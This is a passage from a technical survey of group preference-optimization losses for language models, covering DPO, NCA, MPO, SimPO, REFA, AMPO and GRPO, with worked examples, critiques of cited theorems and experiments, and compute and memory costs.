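A second experiment tested generation. The model wrote new responses during training, a reward model ranked them, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. With plain training, the 8-billion-parameter model won 25.0% of comparisons when trained on two responses per prompt and 23.8% when trained on four. With the correction at ρ = 0.05, it won 27.7% and 28.9%, so the correction accounted for more of the gain than the two extra responses did.

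## Effects on likelihood and response length

During DPO training, the probability of the preferred response often falls along with that of the rejected one. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred response A falls by 10 and that of the rejected response D falls by 30. At β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are −1 and −3, a gap of 2, so the loss is the same as if A had gained 10 and D had lost 10.

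InfoNCA and MPO share this property, since adding the same amount to every implicit reward changes neither MPO's P nor InfoNCA's softmax. Chen and colleagues saw the preferred response's likelihood decline under InfoNCA just as it does under DPO, so using all the responses does not remove the problem.

### How the preferred response loses probability

All of these losses push A's implicit reward up, so the decline needs another explanation. It comes from the shared parameters, since a step that makes D less likely also moves A. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) gives an equation for this. Write s_w and s_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. Under DPO with very small steps, the preferred log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

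‖s_w‖² − ⟨s_w, s_l⟩

and the rejected one at ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − ‖s_l‖². The inner product ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ measures how much the two gradients overlap. If it exceeds ‖s_w‖², the preferred response becomes less likely. With ‖s_w‖² = 1, ‖s_l‖² = 4 and an overlap of 1.5, the preferred log-probability falls at a rate of 0.5 and the rejected one at 2.5, so the gap still grows at a rate of 2.

This can happen only when the rejected response has the larger gradient. That is plausible after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, because gradients tend to be small on text a model already predicts well.

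The decline often follows a short rise. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports this pattern and finds in its analysis that similar responses make a decline more likely. *ACPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take images as well as text. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood also falls on held-out test data.

### Where the lost probability goes

If the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the drop in the preferred response's likelihood. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

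Their simplest experiment used DPO to train a model on a single prompt with one-token answers. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |
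| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another spelling of "no"; Yes |

The result in the first row is harmless, but in the other two the model moved towards the opposite answer. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so the difference between their internal representations has little to do with what they share. A step along that difference can favor an unrelated or opposite word.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of each response, giving H_w and H_l, and compute ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖². This is the comparison in the equation above with the sign reversed. Pairs with high values contributed most to displacement. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-value pairs prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a likelihood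 term for the preferred response.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) defends likelihood displacement. It argues that learning a complex preference, such as general instruction-following, means spreading probability more widely, which lowers the probability of preferred responses because they often lie near the peaks of the reference model's distribution.

The objective behind DPO partly supports this view. At its optimum, a response's log ratio is r/α − log Z(x), so its probability should fall whenever its exp(r/α) is below the reference model's average. When α is small, a few excellent responses dominate that average, and even the best of five samples could rightly lose probability. A falling likelihood is therefore not a failure in itself. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that it is more worrying in mathematics, where few responses are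 correct. The lost probability also may not spread out. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), a small Pythia model concentrated it on outputs that were already very likely.

### Do more rejected responses make it worse?

The equation extends easily to groups. In a one-versus-k loss, the downward pushes on the rejected responses add up to the upward push on A. A's log-probability therefore changes at a rate of

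(push on A) · (‖s_A‖² − weighted average of ⟨s_A, s_l⟩)

Overlap with A is averaged over the rejected responses, so an extra one eases the decline if it resembles A less than the others do and worsens it if it resembles A more. The rejected responses with the highest implicit rewards get the most weight, and they may also be the ones most like A.

Adding a second preferred response should limit the fall in A's log-probability more than adding rejected responses does. Suppose ‖s_A‖² is 1 and A has an overlap of 1.5 with each of B, C and D. At the start of training, A's log-probability then falls at a rate of 0.25 under best-against-worst DPO, 0.375 under one-versus-k and 0.125 under MPO. Per unit of total upward push, the rate is 0.5 for the first two methods and 0.25 for MPO, because MPO also pushes B up, which raises A.

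The closest experiment on language comes from reinforcement learning. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied GRPO, a method that samples several responses and reinforces those with above-average rewards. They sampled eight answers to each math question, trained for a single step on one question at a time, and measured how the log-probability of the correct answers changed. For many questions it barely rose, and for some it fell. When they removed the part of the update that lowers the probability of incorrect answers, the gains were often several times larger. The smallest gains came on questions where the incorrect answers were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format.

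Deng and colleagues' theorem has the same structure as the group equation, adding up the overlap with every incorrect answer and subtracting the overlap with the correct ones. But pushing down the incorrect answers helped overall, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without that push performed 1.3% worse on average. Deng and colleagues got better results by keeping the incorrect answers and weakening the push only on the tokens that most harmed the correct ones.

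Results look more favorable in recommendation. In *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred item's implicit reward rose further and more steadily under S-DPO, the one-versus-k loss, than under DPO. But they used short titles and chose the rejected items at random, so the preferred and rejected items probably overlapped less than two answers to the same question would.

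*DynamicPO* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) shows that the way a loss combines rejected items also matters. The paper reports how often a model picked the right item from 21 candidates on LastFM, a music dataset. With DMPO, which subtracts the average of the rejected items' implicit rewards, accuracy fell from 63.3% with three rejected items to 58.5% with 15, even though the training loss kept falling. With S-DPO, accuracy rose from 63.9% with one rejected item to 67.5% with 19. DMPO pushes all rejected items down equally, including those the model already ranks far below the preferred item, while S-DPO concentrates on those ranked close to it. These results are about accuracy, not likelihood, but they make it unlikely that a simple rule describes the effect of adding rejected responses.

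With up to eight preferred and eight rejected responses per prompt, *GroupDPO* adds a likelihood term by default to keep the preferred responses from becoming less likely.

### NCA: fixing the level as well as the gaps

Chen and colleagues designed NCA, the companion to InfoNCA, to control each response's implicit reward directly. InfoNCA comes from picking the best model's response out of a group. NCA comes from a task with one response, which is equally likely to have come from π* or from the reference model μ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from π* is

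π*(y|x) / (μ(y|x) + π*(y|x)) = exp(r/α) / (Z(x) + exp(r/α))

Here Z(x) does not cancel, because there is no second response to divide by. Chen and colleagues therefore define the model as π_θ = μ · exp(r_θ), with no separate normalizing constant. The model's probability for the same event is then exp(r_θ)/(1 + exp(r_θ)), or σ(r_θ).

Maximum likelihood gives a loss with two parts, −log σ(r_θ) averaged over responses from π* and −log σ(−r_θ) averaged over responses from μ. The same importance sampling as in InfoNCA then gives

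−Σ_i [p_i^target · log σ(r_θ(y_i)) + (1/K) · log σ(−r_θ(y_i))]

The targets are the same as InfoNCA's. The first term raises each implicit reward in proportion to its target, and the second lowers all of them with equal weight. The two balance when exp(r_θ) = π*/μ, which means

r_θ(x, y) = r(x, y)/α − log Z(x)

NCA's solution includes the term −log Z(x), whereas InfoNCA allows any function of the prompt, C(x), in its place. Chen and colleagues call NCA's solution self-normalized because the average of exp(r_θ) over the reference model's responses is 1.

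For the four responses at α = 2, the gradients and the final implicit rewards are:

| Response | InfoNCA, start | NCA, start | NCA, after all four fall by 1 | NCA, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.43 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| C | +0.19 | +0.10 | +0.03 | −1.51 |
| D | +0.23 | +0.11 | +0.05 | −2.51 |

NCA's initial gradients point in the same direction as InfoNCA's but are half as large. If all four implicit rewards then fall by the same amount, InfoNCA's gradients do not change, while NCA's gradient on A doubles and NCA starts to raise B. At NCA's optimum, the best response in the set never has a negative implicit reward, because that response's target is always at least 1/K.

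If β = 1 and the data covered every possible response, InfoNCA would reach the same solution as NCA, because a language model's probabilities always sum to one. The difference between them matters because training sets contain only a few responses per prompt, and probability can shift to text outside them. When β is below 1, only the reference model can satisfy NCA's normalization exactly, so the normalization pulls towards a level without guaranteeing it. This pull is weak when β is small, because the implicit rewards then change slowly.

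With pairs and α close to zero, NCA becomes

−log σ(r_θ(y_w)) − ½ log σ(−r_θ(y_w)) − ½ log σ(−r_θ(y_l))

The preferred response's implicit reward now has a finite target of log 2, or 0.69. At β = 0.1, reaching it makes the response 1,024 times as likely as under the reference model. The rejected response's reward has no lower limit. If the two rewards have fallen to −1 and −4, DPO pushes them apart with gradients of only −0.05 and +0.05, because the gap is already wide. NCA's gradients are −0.60 and +0.01, so nearly all of its update goes toward raising the preferred response's reward.

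### NCA and DPO on reasoning tasks

Chen and colleagues compared the two losses on pairs from UltraInteract, a dataset of multi-step reasoning problems, mixed with pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8×7B for one pass at β = 0.1 and tested them on eight reasoning, coding and math benchmarks. The table gives the eight-benchmark average and the results for four of the benchmarks. Of these four, HumanEval tests coding and the other three contain math word problems.

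| Model | Training | Average | GSM-Plus | SVAMP | ASDiv | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | before | 24.5 | 28.5 | 26.9 | 35.8 | 28.1 |
| 7B | DPO | 25.5 | 12.1 | 34.1 | 46.1 | 31.7 |
| 7B | NCA | 35.7 | 32.3 | 65.3 | 74.3 | 26.8 |
| 8×7B | before | 56.3 | 57.6 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 61.0 |
| 8×7B | DPO | 50.1 | 55.8 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 47.6 |
| 8×7B | NCA | 57.9 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 62.8 |

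On the larger model, NCA gains 1.6 points over the starting model, while DPO loses 6.2, so NCA's benefit is mostly that it avoids harm. NCA's lead is larger on the smaller model, at 10 points, but SVAMP and ASDiv account for most of it. Without those two benchmarks, the averages are 22.3 before training, 20.7 after DPO and 24.3 after NCA.

The likelihood of the preferred responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains the results. This is plausible because the preferred response in a reasoning dataset is often a correct solution. But NCA also changes the strength of the gradient at each stage of training, so DPO with an added likelihood term would have been a useful control. The experiment uses only pairs, so it shows that controlling absolute likelihood may help but doesn't test the value of using more responses.

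Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for math and coding, where good answers are rare and staying close to them matters. They think DPO may suit general instruction-following better, including summarization and role-play, where the data record which of two answers is better but contain no ideal one. Their UltraFeedback results fit this fairly well. With four responses per prompt, NCA scored 7.52 on MT-Bench and 90.31% on the original AlpacaEval, slightly below InfoNCA on both. They also found NCA less sensitive to its settings, while DPO sometimes collapsed when the model moved far from its starting point.

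### SimPO and REFA

Preference training can also change how long a model's answers are. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses usually have lower values. DPO partly corrects for this by subtracting the reference model's log-probability, but its implicit reward is still a sum over tokens. SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, drops the reference model and uses the average per token instead:

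s(y) = (β/|y|) · log π_θ(y|x)

where |y| is the number of tokens. *REFA* gives its loss as

−log σ(s(y_w) − s(y_l) − γ)

The margin γ is the lead the preferred response needs before the loss falls below DPO's loss at a tie. For example, if β = 2, a 200-token response A with an average log-probability of −0.8 has a value of −1.6, and a 100-token response D with an average of −1.0 has a value of −2.0. A leads by 0.4, although its total log-probability is 60 lower.

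This loss also depends on a difference, so the preferred response can still lose probability. Because the loss divides by length, the preferred log-probability now falls if ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ exceeds ‖s_w‖² · |y_l|/|y_w|. Compared with responses of equal length, this threshold is three times as high when the rejected response is three times as long as the preferred one, and a third as high when it is a third as long.

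REFA extends SimPO to groups. It splits the responses at the mean score, as MPO does, and uses the loss

−log [Σ_{preferred} exp(s(y)) / (Σ_{preferred} exp(s(y)) + γ · Σ_{rejected} exp(s(y)))]

With one response in each set, this is exactly SimPO with a margin of log γ. The weighted version, W-REFA, adds a multiple of the signed deviation to each s(y). As in the signed version of W-MPO, this reduces the gradient from the clearest comparisons, although the paper says it makes training focus on them.

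### Can training shorten the rejected responses?

*REFA* argues that averaging over tokens lets a model lower the loss by shortening poor responses, without learning why they are poor. It conjectures that for some coherent responses, uncertainty per token falls as length increases. As evidence, it plots UltraFeedback responses, whose average negative log-probability per token declines with length for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. A shorter response would then have a lower s(y), and the loss falls when s(y) falls for a rejected response.

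The trend is believable because later tokens have more context to help predict them. But the plot compares different responses to different prompts, so it doesn't show what happens when a given response gets shorter.

The larger problem is that the rejected responses are fixed text, so training can't remove tokens from D and the loss can only lower their probabilities. If those tokens include the end-of-sequence token, which marks where a response stops, the direct effect on a short rejected response is the opposite of the claimed one, because the model becomes less likely to stop there. Averaging strengthens this effect for short responses, because the end token has a weight of 1/50 in a 50-token response but only 1/500 in a 500-token response.

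The argument still fails if the model samples new responses between rounds. The model might write shorter poor responses in the next round, but the gradient does not pass through the sampling step, so training does not directly reward it for shortening them.

Training could still encourage early stopping indirectly, because lowering the probability of the next word in a long rejected response frees up probability that could go to ending the response there. *REFA* also describes SimPO's outputs as potentially terse and InfoNCA's as potentially verbose. However, that comparison covers the answers the trained models write, and SimPO's could be shorter simply because it gives less credit for length. A more direct test would train without any length penalty and track the probability of stopping partway through rejected responses.

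### Penalties on the end-of-sequence token

To counter the shortcut, *REFA* adds a penalty to the loss for each response:

λ · P(end at |y|) · max(0, longest length − |y|)

P(end at |y|) is the model's probability of stopping where the response stopped, and the longest length is the length of the longest response to the same prompt. If A, B, C and D have 300, 250, 150 and 80 tokens, the multipliers are 0, 50, 150 and 220. The penalty applies to preferred responses too, so it encourages longer answers in general. For example, it discourages the model from ending where B ended, even though B is a good answer.

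In the ablation on Mistral-7B, raising λ made answers longer, and a moderate value of 5 × 10⁻⁵ gave the best balance between length and win rate. Longer answers could help for other reasons, so this improvement doesn't confirm the shortcut.

Two other penalties control length more directly. The first adds −λ · log P(end at |y|), which makes the model more confident about stopping where the training responses stop. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers got shorter as λ grew, and the length-controlled win rate peaked at about λ = 0.1. The appendix reports this drop in average length but also describes the change as an increase. Results improved with longer answers in one experiment and shorter answers in the other, so the best length seems to depend on the starting model and its training data.

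The second penalty sets a token budget b, penalizing the average probability of stopping before b and rewarding the average probability of stopping after it. With budgets of 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens, average lengths moved towards the target as λ increased, but very strict enforcement lowered the win rate. Larger budgets sometimes produced uneven mixtures of short and long answers, because different prompts need different lengths. Training can therefore control length quite precisely through the end token, whether or not the argument about rejected responses is right.

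## Choosing how many and which responses to train on

Sampling dozens of responses to a prompt is easy, but training on all of them takes a lot of compute, and many of them are near-duplicates. If ten of 32 responses make the same mistake in slightly different words, the tenth adds little new information. Anyone using a group loss therefore has to decide how many responses to keep, and which ones.

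### AMPO's three selection rules

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, keep the best response to each prompt and choose a small set of rejected ones to train against it. AMPO stands for Active Multi-Preference Optimization, and it comes from the same team as MPO. Their experiment has five steps:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes 32 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt.
2. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scores them.
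3. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, so that responses with similar content lie close together.
4. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one, and a selection rule picks k of the other 31 as rejected.
5. The model trains on these k + 1 responses with a one-versus-k loss that has no reference model.

The simplest selection rule takes the k responses with the lowest scores. A second rule sorts the responses into k clusters by their embeddings and takes the lowest-scoring response from each cluster. The third, which Gupta and colleagues call Opt-Select, looks for k responses that together lie close to all the others, especially the bad ones. It minimizes

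Σ_i exp(mean score − score of i) · (distance from i to the nearest rejected response)

This is a weighted k-medoids problem, where a medoid is a data point that represents the points around it. Finding the exact minimum is slow for large sets. A faster method starts with a random set and swaps one response at a time until no swap lowers the total. Gupta and colleagues prove that the resulting total is at most five times the minimum.

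A small example shows how the rules differ. AMPO assumes scores between 0 and 1, so the scores of A, B, C and D are divided by ten here. E is a near-duplicate of D, the embeddings lie on a line, and k is 2.

| Response | Score | Position | Lowest-scored | Clustered | k-medoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | preferred | preferred | preferred |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | unused | unused | rejected |
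| C | 0.4 | 5 | unused | rejected | unused |
| D | 0.2 | 10 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| E | 0.3 | 10.5 | rejected | unused | unused |

The lowest-scored rule fills both places with the same kind of mistake. Clustering avoids this by selecting C. The k-medoids rule also avoids it, but it rejects B, a good answer, instead of C.

There are two reasons for this. First, the exponential weights depend only weakly on the scores, since the worst possible response gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the best. Second, the sum includes A, so the rule gives credit for a rejected response that lies close to the best one. Without A's term, the rule would pick C and D.

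### What the theorem assumes

Gupta and colleagues present a theorem that the k-medoids rule picks the set of k rejected responses that allows the highest expected score. This result assumes that if training drives a rejected response's probability to zero, every other response except the best one has a probability of at most L times its distance from the rejected response, where L is a constant. Suppressing one response therefore also suppresses its neighbors.

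The exemption makes the theorem nearly trivial. Since nothing limits the probability of the best response, a model can put all its probability on that response, whichever responses are rejected. Every set of k then allows the same maximum, which is A's score, so the k-medoids set is optimal but so is any other. The appendix also states the converse, that any set reaching the highest expected score must minimize the k-medoids total, which is false for the same reason.

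A worst-case version would be more useful. The expected score falls short of A's by the sum of (A's score − score of i) times the probability of i. The neighbor assumption limits this shortfall to

L · Σ_i (A's score − score of i) · (distance from i to the nearest rejected response)

Minimizing this limit is again a weighted k-medoids problem, but A now has zero weight and bad responses get much more. In the example, the solution is C and D. So there is a reasonable argument for covering the space of bad responses, but its weights differ from AMPO's.

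The neighbor assumption is also very strong. The probabilities of similar responses do tend to move together, but a short training run lowers a response's probability without bringing it to zero. The distances also come from a separate embedding model, which may place a correct solution next to one with a wrong final number. Exempting the best response is particularly hard to justify, because pushing down responses that resemble it is a known way to lower its probability too.

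### AMPO's results

| Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | 28.4 | 28.4 | 26.9 | 7.93 |
| SimPO, best against worst | 47.6 | 44.7 | 34.6 | 7.51 |
| AMPO, lowest-scored | 50.8 | 50.5 | 35.3 | 8.11 |
| AMPO, clustered | 52.4 | 52.1 | 39.4 | 8.12 |
| AMPO, k-medoids | 51.6 | 51.2 | 37.9 | 7.96 |

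The three AMPO rows share a starting model, a pool of responses, a reward model and a form of loss, so differences between them should mostly reflect the choice of rejected responses. Clustering beats the lowest-scored rule by 1.6 points in length-controlled win rate and 4.1 points on Arena-Hard. A win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval 2 has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the 1.6-point lead could easily be noise. The Arena-Hard lead is more suggestive, though that benchmark has fewer prompts. The k-medoids rule, the one with the theorem, comes second of the three on the first three measures and last on MT-Bench.

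The comparison with SimPO is less conclusive because going from SimPO to AMPO with the lowest-scored rule changes both the number of rejected responses and the loss. The experiment also has no version with k rejected responses picked at random, which would show whether careful selection matters. The experimental section does not state the value of k.

It might also be possible to improve the SimPO baseline. *Finding the Sweet Spot* quotes Meng and colleagues' SimPO result for the same starting model, which used only five samples per prompt and a different reward model. That model's length-controlled win rate is 53.7%, higher than any AMPO version's, but its raw win rate of 47.5% and Arena-Hard score of 36.5% are lower than the clustered version's. The reward model and the tuning may therefore matter as much as the selection rule.

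### More responses or more prompts

The MPO paper has three ablations on the value of extra responses. In the first, Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses, and results on AlpacaEval 2 improved steadily as they raised the number per prompt from two to eight. Their main setup samples five responses and trains on the top two against the bottom two, so the runs with eight must have used a larger pool. If the smaller runs used smaller pools, part of the gain could come from the larger pools containing a better top response.

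The second ablation varied the amount of training data for Mistral-7B. MPO on 25% of the data reached a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on 50%. If MPO uses four responses per prompt and DPO uses two, both runs train on the same number of responses, but MPO sees half as many prompts. MPO also needs half as much sampling and scoring, because DPO picks the best and worst responses from a full set that has already been sampled and scored. The result suggests that adding two responses to an existing prompt can help at least as much as adding a pair for a new prompt.

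The third gave both methods equal training time. Each MPO step takes longer, but MPO was ahead of DPO at every checkpoint. Neither comparison included DPO on several pairs per prompt, which would have used the same responses as MPO.

Larger groups help only up to a point. When *GroupDPO* varied the group size on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, most group losses improved from two responses to eight and then leveled off, with little change or a slight drop at 16. This is plausible because each group takes the top k and bottom k responses from a scored pool, so increasing k adds responses from nearer the middle, where preferred and rejected responses differ least.

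### Is the worst response a good one to reject?

Pairwise DPO also requires choosing which responses to train on, and several studies have examined this choice. *Finding the Sweet Spot* sampled between 5 and 200 responses per prompt and used the best as the preferred response and the worst as the rejected one. Sampling more responses brought no lasting improvement on any of the four models tested, and results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct got clearly worse.

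In the paper's test of 21 pairings, with 200 samples per prompt, the best pairs usually had a preferred response at the maximum or two standard deviations above the mean, and a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing responses two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best response with the worst. Pairs of two good responses worked poorly, with a win rate of only 34.6% when the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean.

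Best-against-worst pairs also had the lowest training loss, which may mean they are too easy. The worst of 200 responses could be garbled or off-topic, and a model can learn to avoid such text without learning much about quality.

Pan and colleagues, by contrast, got slightly better results from rejecting the worst response. The size of the pool probably explains much of the disagreement. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 32 is 2.1 below, and the lowest of 200 is 2.7 below. The worst of 200 is therefore an extreme answer rather than an ordinary bad one like the worst of five. By this measure, AMPO's pool of 32 is about the size at which the worst response is still a good one to reject.

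*Finding the Sweet Spot* recommends the best of n samples as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. The paper calls the lowest of five a proxy for two standard deviations below the mean, although for a normal distribution it is closer to one. It still works reasonably well. Results improved as n rose from 5 to 200 on all four models, apart from a slight drop at the largest n on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

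### How much the rejected response matters

Pan and colleagues also tested the quality of the preferred response separately from the size of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap about the same raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the preferred responses identical raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

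In another experiment, they kept the best responses as the preferred ones and drew the rejected ones from the model during training. Their theory predicts that DPO then behaves almost like supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, if β is small. This is because a model's probabilities always sum to one, so pushing down its own random samples with equal force has no net effect on average. The measured length-controlled win rates were close, at 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for fine-tuning on UltraFeedback prompts, and 19.0% and 18.7% on a smaller dataset.

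The same cancellation would apply to a group loss. While the weights of the rejected responses are nearly equal, adding more random samples to them gives the model little new direction, because it learns what to avoid only when those responses are selected for being bad. This is not a flaw in AMPO, which selects its rejected responses, but it is another reason to add the missing comparison with a random set.

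These findings support focusing more on preferred responses, which MPO does by including several. But in Pan and colleagues' experiment, replacing the best response with the second-best lowered the win rate by 5.6 points. MPO adds the second-best response without removing the best, and these experiments don't show whether that helps or dilutes the training signal.

### Responses from several models

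Taking responses from several models, as UltraFeedback does, can also enlarge the pool. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that this can harm safety training. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs from different sources, using 10,000 prompts for general ability and 10,000 for safety. In one setup, each model wrote all its own responses and a reward model picked the best and worst. Other setups drew responses from a pool of 6 or 11 models, or always preferred a response from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, over the trained model's own.

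The source of the responses made almost no difference on five general benchmarks, but it mattered a great deal for safety. Wang and colleagues gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge how often the model complied. Models trained only on their own responses complied least, those trained on mixed pools complied more, and those taught to prefer a stronger model's responses over their own complied most.

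They attribute this to the pairs being too easy to tell apart. A simple linear classifier could separate the GPT-4o response in each pair from the model's own by a wide margin, and the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. The model could reach that loss by learning GPT-4o's style, without learning what makes a response safe.

The general benchmarks do not test open-ended writing, so they may have missed differences there too. The experiments also used only pairs. A group loss might not solve the problem, because if strong models wrote most of the preferred responses, every added response contains the same clue about who wrote it. AMPO avoids this by sampling all 32 responses from the model being trained, and MPO also samples from the model being trained in its on-policy experiments.

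### Can better pairs capture the same gain?

If DPO improves with well-chosen pairs, part of the reported advantage of group losses could come from comparing them with DPO trained on badly chosen pairs. *GroupDPO* includes results that allow a direct check. Its main DPO baseline uses random pairs, and an appendix reports DPO trained on pairs of the best and worst responses. The table gives the average over math, reasoning, coding and instruction-following benchmarks. The groups have 16 responses for the two smaller models and eight for the largest.

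| Model | DPO, random pair | DPO, best against worst | MPO | DPO, all preferred–rejected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 32.8 | 31.7 | 32.3 | 31.8 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 48.5 | 50.5 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32B | 56.5 | 58.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

On the two Olmo models, picking a better pair achieves between 57% and 83% of the gain from using the whole group. MPO still leads by 1.2 points on the smaller model and 0.4 on the larger. On Gemma, neither group method beats a random pair. The researchers tried only one value of β for the best-against-worst baseline, but four for the other methods on the two smaller models, so the baseline might do a little better with tuning.

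Results from separate papers are harder to compare, but those on AlpacaEval 2 are consistent with this pattern. *Finding the Sweet Spot* trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on its recommended pairs, using 400 samples per prompt, and reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.1% and a raw win rate of 50.2%. MPO reached 49.0% and 50.6% with only five samples per prompt. MPO scored much higher on Arena-Hard, at 46.2% against 37.3%, though the two papers used different reward models. Better pairs may therefore provide much of the benefit of a group loss, but finding them can require many more samples.

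### What the extra responses cost

Generating and scoring responses adds to the compute used for training. As a rule of thumb, generating or scoring a token takes about 2 operations per model parameter, and training on it takes about 6. The table applies this rule to AMPO, assuming the reward model is as large as the trained model and there is no reference model. Its figures are operations divided by the number of parameters and the average response length in tokens, and they exclude prompts and embeddings.

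| Responses trained on, out of 32 | Sampling and scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 12 | 140 |
| 8 | 128 | 48 | 176 |
| 32 | 128 | 192 | 320 |

With 32 scored responses per prompt, training on eight of them instead of two raises total compute by only about a quarter, while training on all 32 more than doubles it. In practice, sampling takes an even larger share of the time than of the compute, because the model generates tokens one at a time and uses its hardware less efficiently than in training. AMPO samples 32 responses to each of roughly 60,000 prompts, or about 2 million in total, and most of them never enter the loss.

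Losses that use a reference model also need its log-probabilities for every response, but these never change, so developers can compute them once and store them.

Memory is often the tighter limit. A group loss depends on all the responses to a prompt together, so simple code holds the intermediate results for all of them until the backward pass, which computes the gradients. *GroupDPO* avoids this with two passes. The first computes every implicit reward without storing anything for the backward pass, then works out the gradient on each one. The second pass treats those gradients as constants and trains on one response at a time, with the loss

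Σ_i (gradient on i) · r_θ(y_i)

This has the same gradient as the original loss at the current parameters. Peak memory then hardly depends on the group size, but the method needs an extra forward pass, which increases training computation by up to about a third.

DPO on every pair takes about as much compute as MPO if the code computes each response's implicit reward once and reuses it. Four preferred and four rejected responses make 16 pairs, but all 16 comparisons use the same eight rewards, and the remaining arithmetic is trivial. If the code instead processes each pair separately, the model has to process 32 responses. Gupta and colleagues criticize all-pairs DPO for this computational overhead in the MPO paper, and the objection is a common one.

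### Sharing the prompt

Standard code also processes the prompt again for every response. *Preference Packing* (Cho, 2026) puts the prompt and all its responses into one sequence, so the model processes the prompt only once. A mask lets each response attend to the prompt but not to the other responses, and each response's position numbers start right after the prompt's. The results are the same as when the model processes each response separately.

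The number of tokens always falls. If the prompt and each response have the same length, a pair takes 3 units of text instead of 4, and four responses take 5 instead of 8. Attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with each other, is less simple because its cost grows with the square of the sequence length. For K responses of equal length, Cho's formula for the ratio of the new cost to the old is

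(prompt + K · response)² / (K · (prompt + response)²)

This is below 1 only if the prompt is more than √K times as long as each response. The threshold is 1.4 times for a pair, 2 times for four responses and 2.8 times for eight. The formula counts comparisons that the mask blocks, so software that skips them would need less computation than it predicts. Packing also saves computation when responses differ in length, because it removes the padding that standard code adds to the shorter ones. Cho warns that packing can increase computation for reasoning models, which write very long responses.

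On three datasets of pairs, packing reduced training time by 20–22% and peak memory by 20–37%. The paper's headline figure, a time reduction of at least 37%, comes from multiplying the measured time and memory ratios. This assumes that developers use the freed memory for larger batches and that speed rises in proportion. The conclusion also mentions memory savings of up to 80%, which the measurements do not support.

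For a 72-billion-parameter model, packing made training 1.53 times as fast, grouping examples of similar length made it 2.62 times as fast, and combining the two made it 3.22 times as fast. Adding packing to length grouping therefore increased training speed by 23%.

All of these tests used pairs, so the savings for groups of four or eight are still a prediction. Packing also conflicts with the memory-saving method in *GroupDPO*, which processes a group's responses one at a time, because the model has to process them together to share the prompt.

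## How group preference losses relate to GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also trains on several scored responses to the same prompt. Unlike InfoNCA and MPO, it is a reinforcement-learning method, so the model generates new responses throughout training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on math questions. PPO, the usual algorithm at the time, trains a second network (the critic) to predict how well a response will score. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the group's average score.

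### One round of GRPO

Each round has four steps:

1. The current model, π_old, writes a group of responses to each prompt. The DeepSeekMath researchers used 64 per question.
2. A reward model or a rule scores each response.
3. Each score becomes an advantage, which is (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The model trains to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

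Write A for the advantage and ρ for π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x), the change in a response's probability since the round began. In step 4, GRPO maximizes the average over the group of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

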